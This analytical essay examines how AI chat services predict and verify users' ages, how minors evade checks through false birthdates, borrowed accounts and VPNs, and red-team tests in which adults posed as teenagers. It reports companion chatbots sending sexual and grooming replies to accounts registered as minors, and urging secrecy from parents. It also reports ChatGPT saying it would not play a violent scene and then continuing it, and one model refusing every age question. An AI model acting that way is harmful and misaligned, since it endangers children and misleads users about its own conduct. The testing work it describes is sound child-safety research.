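When OpenAI introduced age prediction, the system put some adults, including paying subscribers, in the under-18 mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage topics may trigger the mistake. The article relies on users' complaints, which can't show how common the error is. Adults have made the same complaint about age estimation on YouTube and Instagram.

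Some users objected more to the appeal process than to errors in estimating age, and one threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. TechRadar reported that Persona gave OpenAI only a yes or no, but OpenAI now says it receives the user's date of birth or an age estimate.

Meta uses age prediction to enforce its suspension of AI characters for teenagers, and this can go wrong in the same way. The system can block adults by mistake and fail to block some teenagers.

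A company that retrains its system mainly on appeals will see few examples of minors who pass as adults, because they don't report the mistake as wrongly flagged adults do. Unless the company also checks a random sample of accounts against identity documents, the system could gradually flag fewer adults by mistake while missing more minors.

Researchers have similar trouble establishing true ages. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on AI companions, used a language model to screen Reddit posts for likely teenage authors. The model counted a stated age as strong evidence, but nobody verified the ages.

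### What research on text has found

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to an operator's problem. The paper's dataset contains 8,328 generated Chinese dialogues, some based on anonymised requests for psychological help and others on school and adult curricula. Speakers in the 1,665 test dialogues never state their age or stage of life directly. The system prompts a language model to find clues to the speaker's age, quote them from the dialogue and check that each one concerns the speaker, so that it does not mistake a mother who mentions her son's exam for a schoolchild.

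The system caught 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it flagged were minors. These figures imply it missed about 10% of minors and wrongly flagged about 6% of adults. But half of the test speakers were minors, which is unlikely to be true of users of an adult companion app. If minors made up a tenth of users and the error rates stayed the same, about 38% of the people flagged would be adults.

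Real teenagers may be harder to spot than those in these synthetic dialogues, because a model asked to write as a 15-year-old may produce more of the clues that another model associates with that age. Even so, people found some of the dialogues hard. Fifty adults judged 40 of them, chosen to include many difficult cases, and got 72.6% right. Their accuracy fell to 54.8%, barely better than guessing, on the five dialogues that the researchers classed as borderline.

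Results with real conversations are much weaker. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people directly described themselves, then asked a language model to put each person in one of four age brackets. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of a group that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right:

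F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The language model averaged 0.51 out of 1 across the age brackets, compared with 0.23 for always guessing the most common bracket. A conventional classifier using simpler features scored 0.48, so the language model added little.

A single conversation contains even less evidence. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 thousands of real conversations, one at a time, and asked it to choose the user's age group from three options. It scored 0.505, while always choosing the largest group would have scored 0.528. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), age was the hardest trait to infer from synthetic X accounts.

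Neither study of real conversations tested the boundary at 18, because the youngest group in both starts at that age. The nearest evidence comes from Zaman and Garimella's model, which placed 31% of 18- to 24-year-olds in an older bracket. There is little reason to expect 17-year-olds to be easier to classify. Someone who turns 18 in the last year of school will probably have the same homework, friends and hours of use the next day, so operators can't tell from behaviour whether a user has reached the legal age.

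### Whose age the models get wrong

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows how writing style can mislead a model about a writer's age. Lee gave six models three answers to an exam question about happiness, written by a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old, and asked them to match each answer to its author. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, and DeepSeek V4 attributed the answer to an adult in 90% of trials. Claude Fable 5 did so in only 8%. When Lee removed the list of possible authors and asked the models to estimate the writer's age, even the best model guessed close to 17 in only a third of trials.

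Lee chose the three answers because they defied stereotypes, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how often models misclassify teenagers as adults. The findings on confidence matter more for operators. In five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. An operator that used one of these five models and sent only low-confidence cases to the under-18 mode would miss many of the errors. A purpose-built classifier with calibrated scores would be safer.

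Zaman and Garimella also found errors in the other direction. Their model associated contemporary interests with youth and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right bracket. Mistaking a 50-year-old for a 40-year-old would not matter to a companion operator, but the same bias could lead the operator to treat a 20-year-old gamer as a minor.

Dialect and second-language use probably cause errors as well, but the evidence is indirect. The same model often took fluent English as a sign that Nigerian and Pakistani users were American or British. In the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, English proficiency was one of only two traits that the model inferred more accurately than it would have by always guessing the largest group. Models can therefore detect that someone is writing in a second language, and might mistake an adult learner's short, simple sentences for a child's, which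 would be a false rejection. A bilingual teenager who learned formal English at school could be mistaken for an adult.

The models could also misestimate the ages of neurodivergent users. An autistic 16-year-old who writes formally might seem older, and an autistic adult with a strong interest in a children's series might seem younger. These are predictions based on how the models make mistakes, since neither dataset of real chats recorded neurodivergence. An operator could test them by comparing error rates among volunteers who have verified their ages and reported their language background and any diagnosis.

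### Do companion operators have better evidence?

A companion operator may hold months of someone's private conversation, while a pornography site may see little more than which videos a visitor plays. It is natural to think that the companion operator should therefore be better at recognising minors. Zaman and Garimella offer some support. For 212 Indian participants, they compared how well the model could infer age bracket from four kinds of record:

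| Record | F1 for age bracket |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 0.54 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 |
| Google searches | 0.44 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 |

Conversation came first, but only narrowly ahead of YouTube searches, and 0.54 is still a poor basis for deciding who may have sexual conversations.

Voice conversations could help more than text. Stewart and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT-4o each classed more than half of a group of 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13 when given transcripts of 30-second recordings. When given the audio instead, Gemini made this error for 11.6% of the children and GPT-4o for 2.5%. But every child in the study was under 13 and spoke American English, so it can't show whether voice separates 17-year-olds from adults, or how well it works with other accents.

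Companion conversations also have a weakness as evidence of age that ChatGPT's do not, because much of what users write is fiction. A 40-year-old may play a school pupil, and a 15-year-old may play a married detective. The system by Zhang and colleagues is designed to separate clues about the speaker from clues about other people, but its dialogues involve people asking for support or information, not playing characters. ChatGPT also gets a lot of homework, which is good evidence of age and which few people bring to a romantic companion. A general assistant might therefore have better evidence of age than a companion, even if users share more intimate details with the companion.

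### The wait for enough evidence

An operator has no conversation to analyse until a user sends a message. When Zaman and Garimella's model eventually settled on a person's correct age bracket, it needed a median of 70% of their history to do so. For someone with ten months of evenly spread use, that is seven months. The wait may be shorter in some groups, since the average was 54% for all participants but 16% for the Indian group in the comparison above.

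If new users get the adult version by default, a minor can have sexual conversations until the system flags the account. Starting everyone in the under-18 mode protects minors while the system gathers evidence, but adults must then spend weeks in that mode or prove their age another way. Most adults who came for romance would presumably choose to prove it, so the operator would be relying mainly on verification, with prediction as a second check. Opening a new account restarts the wait, which is one reason to treat recent accounts cautiously.

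Zhang and colleagues classed speakers as adults in their benchmark when the evidence was insufficient, which is the riskier default. They note that this label does not verify adulthood, and that a live system could ask the user for clarification or take a more conservative approach.

An operator can act immediately on a direct statement such as "I'm 14", without a complicated model. About one in 200 messages disclosed something about age before Zaman and Garimella removed them. Luka's Replika did not act even on direct statements of age in early 2023. Teenagers who want the adult product will learn not to mention their age, but many others are not trying to hide it.

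### When the check stops working unnoticed

An operator that asks an API provider's model to infer age may not notice when the check breaks. A software library that Stewart and colleagues used garbled recordings before sending them to Gemini. The model still returned confident estimates, averaging 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4, and no error message appeared. Later, OpenAI retired one of the models the researchers were testing. Its replacement refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or 18.

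In a companion app that treats refusals as adults, that replacement would have let in every child. An operator could catch both failures by regularly testing the whole system on recordings or conversations from people of known age, particularly after an update.

### The privacy objection

An operator can infer age without asking for a passport, but it must analyse behaviour that users may not expect it to analyse. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the messages people had sent to ChatGPT, including details of their health, money and relationships. Even when direct self-descriptions were removed, the model that inferred age also inferred gender with an F1 of 0.76 and country with an F1 of 0.86. An operator that builds a system to protect minors could reuse much of it to profile adults for advertising.

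Operators can point out that their servers already process every message to produce a response, and that content filters already scan the conversation. But inferring age creates new information about the user, which the operator may store, get wrong or share. In a companion app, the conversations may also concern sex.

Operators can limit the intrusion by inferring age only when they have a clear purpose. Zhang and colleagues built a separate step that decides whether a request justifies inferring age, so that a mention of school would not trigger it. They also recommend human review and a chance to appeal, and advise against using the result alone for high-stakes automated decisions. A companion operator could wait to infer age until a conversation turns romantic. It would profile fewer people, but it would have to decide just as the risk began, with whatever evidence the conversation had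 provided by then.

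## How minors get past age checks

NIST's error rates for facial age checks don't account for attempts to fool the software, and many of the methods teenagers use don't depend on how accurately software estimates age from a face.

BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) breaks down these methods in detail. BMG surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the UK government in May 2026, ten months after UK rules began to require strong age checks for pornography and some other harmful material. It found that 39% said they had got past an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16, and 32% said they had bypassed a check within a two-month period, according to Fortune (2026).

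| What the child does | What this defeats | Share of children reporting it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a false birth date | A check that takes the user's word | About 11% | BMG Research |
| Uses someone else's identity document | The link between the record and the user | Up to 4% | BMG Research |
| Uses someone else's login or device | A check that an adult has already passed | 9% (login), 8% (device) | Fortune |
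| Uses a disguise or an altered image | The estimate of age from a face | About 1% | BMG Research |
| Appears to be in another country | The rule that triggers the check | 10% | BMG Research |
| Picks a service with no check or an easy one | The whole system of checks | 53% | BMG Research |

The figures for birth dates, documents and disguises are approximate. Each multiplies the 24% of children who had pretended to be someone else by the share of that group who named the method. At least a third of the group named none of these methods, so the true rates could be higher. The surveys also cover all age-limited services, including games and social media with a minimum age of 13, and don't give separate rates for companion apps.

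### How often children beat the stronger checks

The headline rates for minors getting past age checks include many who entered a false birth date. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* says this was the most common method and calls the results less alarming than they look. The association represents companies that sell age checks, but its point is fair, because a false birth date shows only that the service took the user's word. Some services could also make more use of the information they already have. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age limits on chatbots, argues that online providers can often identify child users but claim they can't and do nothing.

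In the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, 16% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get around checks that use a credit card, photo ID or face scan, and 5% said they had done so in the past 12 months. BMG Research found that only 45% of children had faced such a check, which suggests that roughly one in nine of those who had faced one got around one within the year.

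That estimate is crude because it combines two surveys with different age ranges, and Ofcom warns that children may be reluctant to admit to this. It is well above the 3% false acceptance rate for age verification in Australia's trial, but over a year a teenager can try several services and ask an adult for help.

### What liveness detection stops

Liveness detection checks that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, recording, mask or computer-generated face. If the user has to make an unpredictable movement, an old recording is unlikely to match it. A separate safeguard checks that the video came from the device's camera.

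Two error rates describe how well this works:

Missed fakes = fake faces accepted ÷ fake faces presented

False alarms = live users rejected ÷ live users tested

The share of fakes that software misses depends heavily on which kinds the tester tries. Software that catches every printed photograph may still miss an AI-generated video.

Ofcom asked 32 pornography, social media and dating services about their age checks. Of the 29 that estimated age from faces, 25 said they used liveness detection, two were considering it and two used video selfies. Ofcom does not report how many fake faces these systems caught, so its figures don't show how well they work. The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that fakes typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. The association represents vendors, who have an interest in blaming their customers' settings,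 but Ofcom did find services with weak settings.

Liveness detection doesn't stop a disguise, because the child is still a live person on camera. One mother told Internet Matters that her 12-year-old son had disguised his face and passed as 15, according to Euronews (2026). That would get him into a service for over-13s but not a companion service restricted to adults. A much smaller error would let a 17-year-old pass as 18. Services can reduce this risk by setting a challenge age above 18 and requiring another check from anyone estimated to be younger than that. Just under two-thirds of the services using face estimation in Ofcom's sample had set a challenge age, most commonly 21.

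### Retries and repeated checks

A second attempt after a failure helps the minor, while a second check after a pass helps the operator. Suppose a 17-year-old has a 5% chance of passing a face check each time:

Chance of passing at least once in three attempts = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Chance of passing two required checks in a row = 0.05² = 0.25%

These calculations treat each attempt as independent. But a teenager who looks 27 today will probably look 27 next month, so retries help minors less, and repeated checks catch fewer of them, than calculated. It still makes sense to limit retries and to check again later. Some of the services Ofcom examined limited retries or imposed a wait, but most did not routinely repeat the check for active users.

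Repeated checks can also catch an account that has changed hands. They can't do much about a willing adult. A parent or older brother who takes the selfie is live, present and over 18, and can do it again next month. If a check wrongly passes 2% of minors, and 10% of minors can get an adult to complete it for them, the share who get through is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8%

Halving the software's error rate would lower this only to 10.9%.

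It is unclear how many adults would help a minor get past an age check. One in six parents in the Internet Matters survey admitted having done so, according to The Independent's *How children are tricking websites into believing they’re adults* (2026), while only 4% of children in BMG Research's survey said they had learned how from a parent. The surveys asked different questions, and a parent who helps with a game might refuse to help with a sexual chatbot. Asking for parental consent doesn't solve the problem. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026), a service can sometimes verify that a person is over 18 and claims to be a child's parent, but this doesn't establish that they are.

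On a shared device, a child can use a parent's verified account without the parent knowing. The operator could ask for a new selfie whenever a conversation turns sexual, which would stop the child unless the parent helped. But the child could still pick up the device after the parent had passed the new check, and adults would have to scan their faces much more often.

### An apparent change of country

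A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so a user in Britain may appear to be in the United States. This lets minors avoid an age check that the operator applies only in certain countries, but it doesn't help them if the operator checks everyone.

Ofcom has published conflicting estimates of VPN use after the UK rules took effect in July 2025. It now puts daily users of VPN apps at 2.2 million, up from 1.2 million before the rules. Its earlier estimate, which used data from a different supplier, showed a rise to about 1.5 million and then a fall to 900,000 by November. Neither dataset separates children from adults.

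Internet Matters found no evidence that children were turning to VPNs to avoid the new checks (Freeman-Tayler, 2025, *New data shows no rise in children’s VPN use*). BMG Research later found that 54% of children who had used a VPN had started within the past year. That could reflect the rules, but some children would start each year as they get older even without them. Parents are often involved, since 43% of children who currently used a VPN said a parent paid for it.

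*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured what people did after US states passed age-verification laws for pornography sites, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 adults. For every 100 hours the panel had spent on the top 25 adult sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the 50 hours that the restrictions affected, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites without restrictions and 10 stopped.

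Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in most of these states, so adults there could not get access by showing ID. For minors, though, a working age check has the same effect as a block. Brown and colleagues argue that the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds is a useful guide to that of teenagers, although a 14-year-old may find it harder to get a VPN.

No comparable traffic study seems to exist for Australia, which introduced a minimum age for social media in December 2025 and rules on sexual material for AI services in March 2026. Brown and colleagues cite survey evidence that Australian teenagers use VPNs to get around the minimum age for social media.

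In July 2025 the companion operator Chub AI blocked its explicit companions for users in Australia, according to eSafety. When Australians searched for some companions, the site told them that the law restricted the content in their country and added, "Please use a VPN." Chub AI had no robust age check, so it could not keep children from seeing this advice.

Chub AI blocked its whole service in Australia on 1 October. eSafety links the withdrawal to its contact with the company, but it sent its formal notice two weeks after the block, so the notice can't have been the cause. Geo-blocks usually rely on the user's internet address, so the method Chub AI had recommended might also get around this block. Only about eight of the 1,950 children in eSafety's survey had ever used Chub AI, far too few to show whether the block worked.

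### Moving to another service

Of the children BMG Research surveyed, 53% had chosen a service to avoid an age check and 39% had got past one. The 53% probably overstates evasion, because some in that group may have been thinking of sites that don't need an age check.

Ofcom has better evidence of displacement for pornography. It tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for four weeks each, between October 2025 and March 2026. In that time 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those children reached only sites with age checks. Most visits (87%) lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children were moving on in search of a site without age checks. One 14-year-old boy visited one pornography site when Ofcom tracked him before the rules took effect, and 25 when it tracked him afterwards.

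A minor blocked by one pornography site has many others to try. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services. Among the 200 or so most popular, about 90% of the busier sites had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the less busy ones.

Teenagers barred from one companion app could move to a less safe one. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chat, smaller developers set up services to attract the displaced teenagers and advertised on social media, according to the law firm CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). CMS says such services are cheap to run and generally far less safe, but it doesn't estimate how many teenagers moved. Some may have stayed because they couldn't easily take a character and its memories with them.

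A teenager can also run a chatbot at home with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. No operator then checks the user's age or filters the conversation, and regulators have no company to fine. This takes a suitable computer and some technical skill, so it is probably rare, but the surveys did not measure it.

Foreign services are easier for regulators to influence. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added age checks or blocked UK users. But a new companion site can attract teenagers long before an investigation ends.

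### Is a check worth having if teenagers can beat it?

An age check can protect the many children who never try to get around it, even though no check meets the strictest meaning of "reliably".

The case for friction is strongest where children come across sexual material by accident. Of the children in BMG Research's survey who had recently seen explicit sexual content, 40% had most recently found it while scrolling and 25% by searching. Ofcom's tracking also suggests that checks turn some children away. Five children visited pornography sites both before and after the rules, and their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. However, the group is tiny, and four of the five visited more sites than before.

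Dating apps are a closer comparison because people use the same account for months, as they do with companion apps. In December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that had age checks, and Ofcom concluded that the checks seemed to have had little effect on older teenagers. But that figure comes from a panel of only about 128 teenagers, and dating services have since begun adding challenge ages and liveness detection.

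Age checks on companion apps are probably better at preventing unwanted sexual exposure than deliberate sexual use. A teenager who wants company may accept an under-18 mode and would then see fewer unwanted sexual messages from the chatbot. But that mode doesn't offer sexual role-play, so teenagers looking for it have more reason to borrow an adult's account or use another service.

Age checks could lose some of their benefit if the minors they block move to other services. Suppose a check blocks 100 minors, of whom 60 give up and 40 move to another service. Total harm falls only if the new service is less than 2.5 times as harmful per user (100 ÷ 40). Nobody has measured what share of minors move between companion services, or how much more harmful the new services are. An operator with a fairly safe product could therefore make things worse by excluding teenagers. This risk is smaller for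 an operator that offers explicit role-play to anyone.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, opposes age checks for all chatbot users because of the burden on adults. It proposes that parents mark a child's device once and that services with age-restricted content be required to check for the mark. Adults would not have to hand over documents, and a false birth date would no longer work on a marked phone. But the mark would not protect a child whose parents never set it or who borrows an unmarked phone.

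## Tests by adults posing as minors

Surveys of circumvention measure how many children get past age checks, but not what chatbots write to them afterwards. Researchers can't ethically ask a 14-year-old to seek out sexual conversation, so adults pose as minors instead. Advocacy groups, journalists, academics and companies all use this method. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled topics including sex.

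A tester usually opens an account, gives it a child's birthdate or mentions an age in the chat, and then follows a script or plays a persona with a name, interests and worries. Someone then sorts the replies into categories such as refusal, flirtation or explicit role-play. The ages the tester gives determine which safeguard the test examines.

| Age on the account | Age stated in the chat | What the test examines |
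|---|---|---|
| Under 18, on an adults-only service | None | Whether sign-up turns the user away |
| Adult | None | What a minor gets after entering a false birthdate |
| Adult | Under 18 | Whether the operator acts on the statement |
| Under 18 | Under 18, or none | What a known minor receives |

A sexual reply to an account registered to a 14-year-old is the hardest of these failures to excuse, because the operator already had that age on record.

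### Can a minor get in?

Common Sense Media worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, and published its assessment, *AI Companions Decoded*, in April 2025. Nomi and Replika were for adults only, while Character.AI accepted users from 13. According to Futurism, all the apps relied entirely on the age that users gave, so a child could get into an adult service by giving a false age.

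For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers aged 14 to 16 in conversations with ten chatbots. Nomi, Replika and two therapist characters on Character.AI asked users to confirm they were at least 18, but then readily offered support to users who gave a much younger age.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 popular AI companions, excluding those with pornographic content. Nine had a minimum age of 18, but only five of the 15 checked users' ages in any way, even when typing in a birthdate counted as a check.

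General assistants can also recognise a child without acting on it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* reports an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026, with 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges. When the prompts contained explicit clues to age, the chatbots estimated it correctly 93% to 99% of the time, but none blocked the users they had identified as children.

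Common Sense Media found the same problem in autumn 2026, when it tested whether ChatGPT would move minors who had registered with adult birthdates into its teen version, as OpenAI's age prediction is meant to do. Testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They wrote about puberty, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. Fowler (2026), who works for the group, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a week is a long time for a child to go without the teen protections.

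This result is much worse than OpenAI's reported error rate would suggest. If the system missed 12% of minors, it would miss three independent accounts only about 0.2% of the time (0.12³). But these accounts were not independent, since the same group ran them all. The system may also have detected signs that the testers were adults, or it may need more than a week of evidence. None of this explains why it failed to act on a plain statement of age.

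The result concerns age detection, not sexual content. ChatGPT restricts erotica even for adults, so a 13-year-old left in the adult version does not automatically get sexual role-play.

### Character.AI accounts registered to children

The most detailed test of what companion AIs send to users registered as minors is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), which the parents' group ParentsTogether Action produced with the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign. Its researchers created five personas aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI. Four were registered at their stated ages, and the 12-year-old was registered as 13, the platform's minimum age.

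For each persona, the researchers picked ten chatbots that suited the persona's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 chatbots for 15 minutes and stated the persona's age within the first five. They dropped 24 chatbots that offered few ideas or questions of their own, and talked to the other 26 for longer.

In about 50 hours, the testers logged 669 harmful replies and coded 296 of them, about one every ten minutes, as grooming or sexual exploitation. All 296 came from characters presented as adults, and they included flirting, kissing, undressing and simulated sexual acts. Several chatbots told testers to hide the relationship from their parents.

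However, the category also covered excessive praise, offers of gifts, and intimate but non-sexual touching such as cuddling. Some of these can be part of grooming, but fewer than 296 replies were explicit. The rate also partly reflects how the researchers chose their chatbots. The first round took 12.5 hours, so roughly three-quarters of the time went to the 26 chatbots that had been the most forthcoming.

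Even so, the accounts carried children's birthdates and the testers repeated the ages in the chat, so an age check could not have helped. Character.AI had also already launched its stricter model for teenagers. The company's filters blocked some derogatory language in replies to child accounts but missed a good deal of romance between adult characters and children.

Common Sense Media had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025. *Social AI Companions*, published by its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that sexual content was easy to reach on the companions tested, even with Character.AI's teen protections on. It gives no count of attempts or failures, so it supports the finding but does not establish a failure rate. The Markup (2025) reports that neither Nomi nor Character.AI responded to the results, though Nomi condemned inappropriate use of its product and said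 it was working to strengthen its defences.

One user's account matches what the testers found. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes someone whose chatbot began flirting during role-play and kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. Nobody verified the user's age, but the user was not following a tester's script.

Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, so these results no longer apply to children who give their real birthdate there.

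### The Wall Street Journal's test of Meta

The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's chatbots after hearing that some Meta employees were concerned. Over several months, its reporters held hundreds of conversations with the official assistant, Meta AI, and with user-created characters, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Some of the chatbots spoke in celebrities' voices. Testers posed as users aged 13 to 17, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

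Both kinds of chatbot had sexual conversations with users who said they were minors, and sometimes escalated the conversations. Meta's rules were partly at fault. They banned explicit content but reportedly made an exception for romantic role-play (Fortune, 2025), and the company's internal guidelines also allowed romantic conversations with children.

Meta didn't deny the results but called the testing "manipulative and unrepresentative", according to TechSpot. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the AI responses users under 18 received over 30 days, EMARKETER reports.

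That is one reply in 5,000, which sounds rare. But a teenager who received 1,000 replies in a month would have this chance of seeing at least one sexual reply, if they were spread evenly:

1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The sexual replies were probably not spread evenly among teenagers. Most teenagers may have asked only for help with homework, while a few had long romantic conversations that contained nearly all the sexual replies. In that case, far fewer than 18% of teenagers would have seen any, but some would have seen a great many. The share of teenagers who received sexual content would be more informative than the share of replies. Meta's figure also depends on how the company defined sexual content and how much of it was detected.

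The Journal's findings and Meta's figure can both be right, because reporters who sought a romantic conversation could get one while most teenagers' conversations were about something else.

Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025) reports that OpenAI was also fixing a bug that month, which had let ChatGPT produce sexual content for accounts registered to minors.

### ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's October 2026 test is larger and better documented than its work on companions. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half run before OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August and half after. The researchers used the same prompts and kinds of accounts in both periods to look for changes. One set had 168 prompts about topics such as friendship and attachment, which they ran on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and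 a 17-year-old.

ChatGPT refused every prompt for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch, and steered the conversation elsewhere. When a tester confessed to a crush, it declined the romance. It also gave advice on puberty and coming out that was generally suitable for the user's age. A filter that blocked all mention of sex would have withheld that advice.

The safeguards against romance in ChatGPT for Teens were weaker when testers implied a relationship without declaring one. When a tester asked a jealous question, as if to a partner, the chatbot answered as the partner. It also played the partner when a tester offered to buy it clothes. These exchanges were not sexual, but OpenAI had promised that the chatbot would not use romantic language with teenagers.

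In violent role-play, ChatGPT sometimes said it would not play a scene, or would keep it mild, and then continued the scene anyway. The Youth AI Safety Institute did not report this for sexual role-play. It also did not test voice conversations, image generation or group chats, where sexual content could get through even if the text filter works.

Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, largely because it failed to respond properly to teenagers in crisis. The rating is therefore poor evidence about sexual content, where the product's results were among its best. The launch also can't explain much of the refusal behavior, because ChatGPT was already refusing the same prompts in July.

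OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, and that much of it might have finished before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Parental controls send alerts to parents and let them manage settings, so a delay in activating them could explain missing alerts, but not the romantic replies or why accounts registered to 19-year-olds never moved to the teen version.

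### Products that ban sexual content and products that allow it

The tests only partly support the expectation that a product that bans sexual content for everyone is safer for minors than one that allows it for adults. A ban should be safer because a minor mistaken for an adult would still not be allowed sexual content.

| Product and period | Rule at the time | Testers' accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
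| ChatGPT for Teens, August–September 2026 | Erotica restricted for everyone | Registered as 13–17 | Refused all prompts for romantic or sexual role-play, but accepted some implied romance |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Pornographic content banned for everyone | Registered as 13–15 | 296 replies coded as grooming or sexual exploitation in about 50 hours |
| Meta's chatbots, early 2025 | Explicit content banned, reportedly except in romantic role-play | Posing as 13–17 | Sexual conversations, with no failure rate |
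| Nomi and Replika, 2025 | Service for adults only | Modelled on teenagers | Entry by self-declared age, sexual content easy to reach |

Character.AI failed despite its ban on sexual content, so a ban protects minors only as well as the operator enforces it. ChatGPT's age prediction also failed, but its ban limited the damage where it worked. Nomi and Replika had no such ban, so a minor who entered a false birthdate could get whatever the service offered adults.

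Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok was poor at identifying users under 18 and frequently generated sexual material.

ChatGPT's better result can't be credited to its ban alone, because ChatGPT is a general assistant and was tested a year after Character.AI, with different prompts. Companions are also less likely to have a written policy on sexual content. Eight of the 15 companions in Brewster and colleagues' sample had one, compared with nine of the ten general assistants. A fair comparison would run the same script on both kinds of product in the same month, and nobody seems to have published one for sexual content.

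### Objections to the method

Operators object that the testers are not children. This matters a lot when testing age prediction, because an adult's hours of use and writing style may reveal their age. It matters much less when testing what the product shows to known minors, since an operator should apply its under-18 rules to any account with a child's birthdate on file, whoever is typing. If a product bans sexual content for everyone, the tester's real age makes no difference.

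Testers also push harder than most users. In ParentsTogether Action's tests, researchers raised sensitive topics in some conversations and the chatbot did in others, but the total does not separate the two. Some children also write at length, though. In the keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues, sexual and romantic role-play were among the most common uses of chatbots and had some of the highest word counts. Long romantic test scripts don't represent how a typical teenager uses a chatbot, but they are a reasonable model of use by the minority most likely to encounter a safeguard failure.

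A harder objection to answer is that these tests can't show how often minors receive sexual replies in ordinary use. Testers choose the topics, the characters and the length of the conversation, so "one every ten minutes" is the rate only for their 50 hours of testing. The researchers tried 50 of the about 18 million chatbots that Character.AI hosted. Only the operator can count how often real accounts registered to minors receive sexual replies, which is why Meta's figure was useful despite its flaws.

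The reviewers' ratings add more uncertainty, because Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed in the ChatGPT test. Brewster and colleagues used a better design, in which two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them, but the conversations were about health crises, not sexual role-play.

Most of the groups that run these tests want stricter rules, which gives them a reason to look for failures and to define harm broadly. ParentsTogether Action recommends limiting Character.AI to verified adults, and Common Sense Media campaigns for legislation on children and technology. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, which could make it more lenient. ParentsTogether Action published its full transcripts, which makes it easier for readers to guard against bias.

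The companies' terms of use may discourage more neutral testers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told a US Senate subcommittee about his group's tests using accounts modelled on teenagers (Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). In written answers afterwards, Torney (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's policies prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and that Meta's forbade users to override its safety filters. A university may be less willing than a newspaper to break such terms. An operator that forbids outside tests has a weak case for calling the existing ones unrepresentative unless it publishes its own test results.

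Results also go out of date quickly. After the Journal contacted Meta, the company blocked sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors, and 404 Media reported that Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio, where users make and share characters. Results can also vary by location. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a test of a different safeguard, in which ChatGPT's self-harm alerts reached parents in the UK and Ireland but not in the US or Canada. Common Sense Media ran its ChatGPT tests only from the San Francisco Bay Area.

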